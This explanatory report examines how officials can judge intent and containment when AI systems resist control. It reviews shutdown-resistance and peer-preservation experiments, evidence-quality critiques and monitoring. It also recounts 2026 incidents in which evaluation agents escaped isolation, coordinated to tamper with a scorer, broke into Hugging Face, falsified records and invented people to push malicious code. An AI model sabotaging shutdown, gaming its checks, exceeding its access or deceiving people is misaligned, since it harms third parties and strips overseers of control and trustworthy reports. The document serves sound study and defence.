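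Repetition matters because the same model may behave differently on each attempt. If a model stops as instructed in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a model that receives 10,000 such requests would resist about 30 of them. Investigators should also vary the wording of the test, because repeating identical wording can't show whether different wording would change the result.

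Most of these tests require a copy of the model and control over its surroundings, both of which the developer might have during an emergency. A developer with the transcript of an incident could adapt the method in *ShutdownMod* by replaying the transcript up to a certain point and then adding a clear order to stop. For an unidentified system on somebody else's servers, obstruction may be the only available test. Revoking a stolen key or isolating one facility is useful in itself, and investigators can watch whether the activity returns by a new route.

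A refusal to stop is evidence of intent only if the system had reason to accept the order. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. An agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage. If a government agency sends an unsigned order to an unfamiliar AI agent and the agent keeps working, the agent may be doing what its developer designed it to do.

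### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known experiments on this question are reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers tested whether models would act to prevent their own shutdown. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they warned the model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was working on. The model could let this happen or interfere with the shutdown program and continue.

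OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the program in 79 of 100 trials, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

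According to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, researchers at Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions were a simpler and better explanation for the behaviour than self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority.

To test this, the DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and changed one thing at a time, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

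| Version | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials. The researchers also found no resistance from o3 or the smaller o4-mini with the clearer instructions, in 500 trials of each version. If the models had valued survival for its own sake, they should have shown some resistance both when threatened with replacement and when shut down after the work was done.

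Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the cases where it had no advance instruction about shutdown and did not comply. The share was 89% among the smaller number of failures after an advance instruction. Gemini may therefore have resisted in some cases because it treated the setting as a test.

Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well. News Ghana reports that Grok 4's resistance fell from 92.6% to 72% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, but rose to 97% when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, the part of a model's input meant to carry more authority. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models also resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again.

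The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment and confirmed that it was less effective than their own wording, so both teams could be right about their own experiments. Because the wording mattered so much, the DeepMind researchers concluded that the environment was too noisy to reveal a weak preference for survival, although they did not rule one out. One of Palisade's researchers answered that, with enough searching, people can find wording that removes almost any behaviour, so finding such wording doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred without it.

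Palisade and the DeepMind researchers disagree less about motive than news reports of a "survival drive" suggest. Palisade says it never claimed that the models had such a drive, and the title of its paper names incomplete tasks as the cause of the resistance. The DeepMind researchers also found that Gemini was trying to complete what it treated as its main goal.

Some of the conduct was intentional by the definition used here. Renaming a shutdown program, or removing the permission it needs to run, gets around an obstacle to the model's goal of finishing the problems. Ambiguous instructions explain why the model gave that goal priority, but they don't make the sabotage accidental. However, the DeepMind researchers argue persuasively that the goal came from the user's request and that a clear order could override it.

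That would reassure a developer more than it would the official. A developer can rewrite the instructions before using the model again, but a system that has escaped may no longer follow anyone's instructions.

The later paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) partly supports both sides. It accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but points out that resistance in Palisade's tests would have caused no significant harm, and that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

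Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on more varied work. They ran 63,000 tests in which the agent could verify the stop request. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of programming tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. When they had earlier sent the same requests without any means of verification, several models complied much less often:

| Model, on one set of programming tasks | Non-compliance without verification | Non-compliance with verification |
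|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Much of the resistance disappeared once the agents could check who was asking. Verification may not fully explain the drop, because the agents in those tests also received an explicit list of possible responses that included stopping.

Even so, some resistance remained. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified the request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work. Since it had already verified the request, its response can't have come from doubt about the source, though it may have come from the goal of delivering the work.

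These rates are much lower than Palisade's, although the studies aren't directly comparable. In the programming tasks, for example, Biyani and colleagues recorded agents' proposed commands but did not run them. An agent that went on working counted as non-compliant even if it did not try to disable anything.

### Agents that sabotage another agent's shutdown

If unfinished work explains most shutdown resistance, agents with no work to finish should rarely resist. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested this with groups of agents told only to explore their surroundings, which included a mechanism for shutting one of them down. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung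 in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

A control condition is a version of the experiment that leaves out the factor under study. Here it shows that the agents did not sabotage shutdown mechanisms at a constant rate wherever they found them. If the 8.4% rate of sabotage in the control runs would have occurred anyway, the factor that differed accounts for about 78% of the sabotage in the main runs. But the paper does not specify what the control runs left out, so it is unclear what the 78% means. If the control agents had no partner to protect, the partner's presence might be the cause. If the shutdown mechanism was less conspicuous in the control runs, the difference might only show that agents told to explore will interfere with whatever stands out.

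Even a perfect control could show only that a partner's presence raises the rate of sabotage, not what motivates the agents. They might be trying to ensure the partner's survival, imitating stories about loyal companions, or acting out what they take to be the point of the exercise. The official also cannot treat the ratio of 38.3 to 8.4 as a likelihood ratio for intent, because the two figures come from different experimental conditions, not from cases of deliberate and accidental conduct.

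The study's other variations bear more directly on intent. Sabotage increased when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents were present, and decreased when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced it but did not eliminate it, so ambiguous instructions are at most part of the explanation. But presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, so any goal behind it was not very persistent. These results are better evidence that agents can interfere with a shutdown unprompted than that they would keep trying against determined opposition.

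News coverage could easily give an official a stronger impression that the behaviour is deliberate. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that 38% of AI agents sabotage their own shutdown and that they talk of murder. The 38% is a share of runs, not of agents, and the agents in those runs were protecting another agent. The talk of murder is a reason to look more closely at what the agents did, but models learn from human writing, which often describes killing in emotional terms, and they may be repeating that language.

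Related experiments have found similar effects. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compared shutdown decisions by four models with and without information about another AI system. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The comparison shows that context can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected another model without being told to, in up to 99% of cases when the other model had been cooperative. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that this apparent loyalty may be statistical mimicry of human social behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more robust to conclude that "models are just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

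Wallich's caution makes sense for claims about loyalty, but mimicry could matter just as much as loyalty for containment if it leads an agent to disable a switch. The official should be careful about assigning AI agents to monitor or shut down other agents, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

### How good the evidence is

The most general criticism of this research comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They see a risk of research on scheming making the same mistakes.

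Official briefings can contain these mistakes too. An adviser may present a memorable transcript in which a model writes that it must save its partner, without mentioning how many other transcripts contain nothing of the kind. The adviser should also report how many runs there were, how often the behaviour occurred, and how changing the conditions affected it.

Some later studies have answered part of the criticism. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues decided in advance which changes in the files would count, and compared matched versions of each task. Biyani and colleagues reported rates across many kinds of work and warned that the reasons agents gave do not establish an underlying motive. Neither method requires treating the models as human. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because researchers can change a model's behaviour by rewording a prompt but cannot predict which wording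 will work. Palisade admits that it lacks "robust explanations" for why models sometimes resist.

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues examined the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". No study was strong enough to support a firmer judgement that any of the properties was present, and none scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use.

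Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe how good the evidence is and which way it points, not to estimate probability. They explicitly reject reading it as "unlikely", as an official might. They also note that the models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, that influential studies with striking results were probably over-represented, and that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous properties realistically without unacceptable risks.

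That last point is a fair reply to anyone who treats weak evidence as proof of safety, but it does not make the evidence stronger. If nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, the official should remain uncertain. The laboratory results justify taking the possibility of adaptation seriously from the start. But the rates range from near zero to over 90% depending on the model and the wording, so the official cannot infer from them how likely this particular system is to adapt.

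### The case for ignoring intent

Some people would leave intent out of the decision and base it only on whether the accountable people can still stop the system in time, which is the test in the Eurasia Review article.

One good reason for this view is that a power station that an AI system disables by mistake is just as disabled as one it attacks deliberately. Another is that many agents can cause harm together without any of them pursuing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into failures that nobody wanted.

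Proof of intent may also be impossible to get. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials in a controlled environment without settling why models resisted shutdown, so an official with a few hours and incomplete logs is unlikely to do better. Requiring proof could also let the most dangerous systems avoid containment, since a capable and deceptive system might make its behaviour look like a series of ordinary faults.

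These arguments are convincing about motive. The official doesn't need to know whether a system is protecting itself, finishing a task or imitating a character. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* doubts that resisting shutdown to finish a task is clearly distinct from a general tendency towards self-preservation.

The arguments are weaker against a definition of intent based on conduct, because whether a system adapts affects how well each measure would work. An adaptive system may also cause more loss by finding new targets when people protect the old ones. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that isolating a facility does 1 unit of harm, cutting the national network does 200 and shutting down infrastructure does 600. Suppose also that these measures have a 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 chance of stopping a fault, but only a 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 chance of stopping an adaptive system.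 The table shows the harm each measure would prevent on average, minus the harm it would do, if the threat were certain to be real.

| Measure | Fault that would do 1,000 units of harm | Adaptive system that would do 1,000 | Adaptive system that would do 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one facility | 799 | 99 | 499 |
| Cutting the national network | 600 | 0 | 800 |
| Shutting down infrastructure | 300 | −300 | 900 |

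Isolating the facility is worthwhile in every column, so the official can ignore intent when ordering it. The same applies to closing accounts, revoking keys and ending a training run. The official can order any of these measures once an authorised person has tried to stop the system and failed.

Shutting down infrastructure is the best choice only against the adaptive system that would do 5,000 units of harm. Against a fault, it is better than doing nothing but worse than the milder measures. Against an adaptive system that would do only 1,000 units of harm, it is worse than doing nothing. An official considering a shutdown should therefore ask for evidence both that the system has already worked around lesser obstacles and that it could do far more damage than the shutdown would. Proof of intent alone would weaken the case for a shutdown, because it would lower the expected chance of success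 without showing that the system could do more harm.

Cutting the national network falls between these cases because a fault can spread. A program that copies itself by one fixed method has little or no intent, but it could reach thousands of machines in a day. If it had already left the first facility, isolating that building might have only a 0.05 chance of success and prevent a net 49 units of harm, while cutting the network could still prevent 600. Evidence of wide and continuing spread could then justify the cut without any finding about intent. If the system has not spread widely, the official should want to see it adapt to smaller measures before disconnecting the country.

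## How long verification took in two incidents of July 2026

OpenAI unintentionally ran an obstruction test of this kind in July 2026. Some of its AI agents were taking ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they broke into a server that supplied them with software packages and used it to reach other machines. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way to the internet.

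Between July 11 and 13, these agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI found out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The fullest accounts of what the agents were trying to do appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack began.

### Which dates are right

Published accounts disagree about when the attack started. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 dates the compromise to July 11–13.

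Both can be right, because Hugging Face counts an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other organisations' systems. OpenAI's event log is consistent with this. The campaign began on July 9, when agents started running code in a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud computing company, which they later used as a base. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, when the agents first obtained secrets from its production systems at 04:38 UTC.

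The table rates how confident the people best placed to know could have been at each date. The ratings are rough judgements based on the published accounts.

| Date | Presence | Source | Extent | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 7, evaluations resume | High for the June activity, but nobody knew whether it would recur | High: OpenAI's agents | Moderate: mainly one server | Low: nobody had studied it closely |
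| July 11–13, the attack | None at OpenAI, and at most early signs at Hugging Face | None | None | None |
| July 16, Hugging Face's disclosure | High: AI agents carried out the break-in | None: model and operator unknown | Moderate within Hugging Face, low beyond it | Moderate that the conduct served a goal, none about which goal |
| July 20, OpenAI's finding | High | Moderate, then high as records matched | Low | Low to moderate: probably connected with the evaluation |
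| August 26, the two reports | High | High | High for Hugging Face, moderate elsewhere | High that the agents worked around obstacles, moderate about why |

### Warnings before the attack

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had verified that a system was running, whose it was, and that it had gone beyond what anyone had authorised. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were leaving one another messages on the package server and using it to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

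The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered, even though responders had identified the board in June.

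That gap probably affected the decision to resume. Someone who hears only that a server had a flaw will expect the repair to solve the problem, but if they also hear that agents have been cooperating to get around their restrictions, they will expect the agents to look for another route.

The agents that found the new route were different runs from those that had lost the old one, but many of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while agents still had the earlier message board and internet access. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded this model for probing its surroundings. The adaptation therefore happened partly in training, so a new run could start with the habit of probing.

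Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is the clearest case of failing to act, because staff had a largely correct explanation available and still let the run continue.

### July 16: an AI with no known operator

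Once the agents could run code on a single Hugging Face machine, they gained high-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours, on a weekend. By the following Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face had closed the flaws the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials, informed the police and published an account of the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confidently attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The evidence was more than 17,000 recorded events, spread over many short-lived computing environments. As with the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, such a record shows that software did the work, but it doesn't rule out a person directing it.

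The company had not identified the model and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had checked its published software and found no tampering.

Hugging Face suggested that the model might be either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. In fact, most of the agents were using an unreleased model inside a developer's own evaluation. An adviser who had divided all the probability between Hugging Face's two explanations would have left none for the true one. The one good clue was Hugging Face's observation that the intruder appeared to use software built for security research, which would be as consistent with an evaluation as with a criminal attack.

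Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and reports that it then did in hours what would usually take days. Investigators who have not arranged for such a model beforehand could lose much of the time available for verification.

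As late as July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported only that an AI agent framework was behind the break-in. An official relying on published information would still not have known who could stop the agent.

### July 20: two sets of records match

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's package server. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

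The connection came from a routine request. OpenAI's responders found some Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail in the timeline.

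The match between the two companies' records was strong evidence because the companies had collected them separately, which made the records nearly independent. One shared credential might have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some credentials on public websites where anyone could have picked them up. Chance is a much harder explanation to accept when the same stolen credentials, storage account and server name appear in both investigations.

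Finding the source took four days from the first public disclosure, even though both companies were competent and cooperative. They might have found it sooner if they had compared technical details on July 17, because the name of OpenAI's server could have been enough to start an inquiry. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and had not yet considered that it might be the source.

Establishing the extent took longer. On July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models involved. Two days later OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version, little used, of a model from the same family. The July 23 report had been wrong for six days, even though OpenAI was searching for its own models on systems it controlled. Authorities looking for copies on other people's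 computers would have much less information.

### August 26: what the agents were after

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up on the package server, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

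Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because the weakness they had to exploit did not allow it. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task without solving it. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer and disqualify them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the program.

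This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke in to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI gives a slightly different motive, saying the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had likewise reported in late July that they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence for the main motive, since many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and in their written reasoning they most often gave the scorer as their reason for joining. Some agents did want task solutions, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

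The agents clearly acted with intent by the definition based on conduct, because they pursued a goal, divided the work and found new routes when old ones failed. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They did not necessarily want to harm Hugging Face. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

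An official would have drawn different conclusions from these findings than from the news of July 16. Ending the evaluation is a promising way to stop agents that want to pass it, since they have little reason to continue once it is over, whereas agents that wanted to survive or to damage Hugging Face would have had a reason to carry on elsewhere. The attack's decline fits the first motive. Many runs, including those of its main coordinators, ended early on July 12, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it cannot have ended them in response.

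### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had more access than outside investigators usually get, but it was still narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. The extra time mattered because, until the last visit, they mistook the name of one of the leading agents for the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or the July 19 break-in on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) said on July 29 that it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the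 models had done inside its own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published the next day, estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Without the research model, the investigators could not run the kinds of experiment that help to separate deliberate conduct from error, such as giving it the same task under different conditions to see what changed its behaviour.

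Another weakness was that the investigators left much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", because there were about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The AI analyst failed to say plainly that this was deceptive, and a second analyst then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators found no sign that either analyst was lying, but a model that tends to excuse conduct like its own could distort a finding about intent without lying.

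The agents had also falsified parts of some records. A log that a suspected system can alter is therefore weak evidence about that system until investigators have compared the log with a record the system could not alter.

These limits affect some findings more than others. Hugging Face could compare the agents' activity with logs from its own machines, so evidence of the break-in, and of much that the agents did inside, comes from more than one organisation. The account of the agents' motive depends much more on transcripts that OpenAI supplied and its models helped to interpret. Moderate confidence in that account seems right after four weeks of work, which is longer than any official could wait during an emergency.

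### Would a better monitor have caught it?

Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of AI systems that monitor other models' reasoning and actions and alert staff to trouble. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if the system had been running in July.

That may well be true, but it is weak evidence about how the system would perform next time, because OpenAI improved its methods for finding this type of behaviour after studying this incident. A fair test would use cases that the designers had not seen. Even then, a single success would prove little, because a monitor that caught only one such incident in 20 would have a 5% chance of passing a one-incident test.

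The claim also leaves out false alarms. In an evaluation with 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 200 false alerts, and a real one could easily get lost among them. A monitor that flagged every agent would have given OpenAI more than a day's warning, but nobody could have told from it which agents needed attention.

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. From an alert on July 9 or 10, staff would have learned that agents were exchanging messages through the package server and reaching machines they shouldn't. Responders had learned much the same on June 27 but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That change may matter more than the improved monitor.

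### An hour at the AI Security Institute

A second incident later that month shows how quickly an organisation can act when it controls the machines. The UK AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure models' hacking skills. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

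According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

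Staff needed hours and days more to work out what had happened. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it still can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the setting was fictional.

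The hour covers only the response. The unauthorised activity had begun on July 25, so the institute did not notice it for up to three days. It had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came from general security checks. If the agent had not used Tor, the activity might have gone on longer.

The institute also had an easier problem than Hugging Face did. The suspicious traffic came from its own machines, so it knew immediately whose agents they were and could switch them off. OpenAI was in a similar position each time its own monitoring raised an alert.

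| Alert | What staff established early on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 27 | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching other machines through a server | Let the run continue |
| OpenAI, July 5 | Someone had gained administrator control of the server | Took it offline the same day and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Unusual account activity came from an ExploitGym run | Began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
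| AISI, July 28 | An agent had proposed malicious code to a real project | Ended all runs within an hour |

During the delay on July 19 between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One of them solved its assigned challenge at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before responders began shutting down the evaluation.

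### Why stopping a run need not wait for an explanation

On June 27 it would have been reasonable to stop the run even without knowing what the agents were trying to do. Suppose the lost research time would have done 1 unit of harm, a serious break-out would have done 100, and stopping had a 50% chance of preventing it. The action threshold would then have been 2%. The agents had already crossed one boundary, so it was easy to defend, at the time, an estimate of more than 2% for the chance that they would cross a more serious one.

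Knowing why the agents acted as they did would also have made little difference to the choice of whether to end the run. They might have been cheating, following a badly written task or exploring by accident, and ending the run would have stopped them in each case. Hugging Face's first steps, too, made sense whoever was behind the attack, so the company could complete them without yet knowing which model was involved.

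Stopping an intruder early can destroy evidence or warn the intruder that someone is watching. This is a serious concern if the intruder can continue from somewhere else. It is less serious for an evaluation that runs on the organisation's own machines, because staff can stop the agents without deleting the records. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5.

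None of this would have justified drastic containment. An official reading Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 would have learned that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin had broken into an important company, which sounds much like the start of a loss of control. But the attack's last recorded action was already more than two days old, and four days later it turned out that one company could stop the agents by ending an evaluation. Cutting the national network would have caused great harm and might have made it harder for the two companies to discover that their records matched.

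Stopping the runs did not fully contain either incident, because the agents had left behind material that later agents could use. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had stored on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. In the institute's incident, one agent had posted public notes on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute had to work with GitHub to remove this material. Staff can end a run within an hour, but cleaning up after it takes at least as long as finding out what it did.

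## What goes wrong when the alarm is mistaken, or believed too late

Nobody ordered drastic containment in July 2026, so neither incident shows what harm a wrong decision would have done. Better records survive from the Cold War, when American and Soviet officers had minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. In three episodes between 1979 and 1983, their screens showed attacks that were not happening. The officers realized this in time, mostly because they could check the screens against other instruments.

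### Three attacks that did not exist

NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, analysed American warning data from satellites and radars. It sent the results to other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and a command centre in the Pentagon.

The best official accounts of the two American cases are Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), and Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). For the Soviet case, Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* give the duty officer's reasons.

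| | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 | September 26, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screens | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Two submarine missiles, then more, then land-based missiles | One American missile, then four more |
| What contradicted them | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing | No sensor detected anything, and the numbers differed between command posts | Ground radar detected nothing, and five missiles were too few for a real attack |
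| Time to check | Under six minutes | A few minutes | A few minutes, until radar should have seen the missiles |
| Who judged the warning false | Officers in a conference called by the Pentagon command centre | Duty officers at the command posts, then NORAD's commander | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer |
| Cause | Test data in the live system | A faulty chip | Sunlight reflected from clouds |

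The November warning had the signatures of an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles, according to Wright (2015) in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. It also appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But all the screens were showing output from one computer, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report.

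NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to make the response sound orderly, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's records, so his version is probably right. Accounts also differ on timing. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gives six minutes, as Brown does, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

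Investigators never fully explained the error. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already assured Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer made a recurrence impossible. Seven months after the first alarm, the system produced another false warning of an attack in a different way.

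This time the cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see what they were sending, so when SAC telephoned about the missiles, they answered that they had no sign of any.

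SAC's duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference also triggered other preparations. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. Three days later NORAD recreated the conditions of June 3 to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews went to their aircraft again.

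A false alarm can also reach a senior official before the correction does. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call reporting about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 3, 1980. June fits better, because Hart and Goldwater put that alarm at 2:26 a.m., and a later posting by the National Security Archive quotes Brzezinski's military assistant calling that night's conference call "eerie". In either case, Brzezinski knew only what his assistant told him, while the duty officers could look at the sensors. The official in the opening example would probably be in Brzezinski's position.

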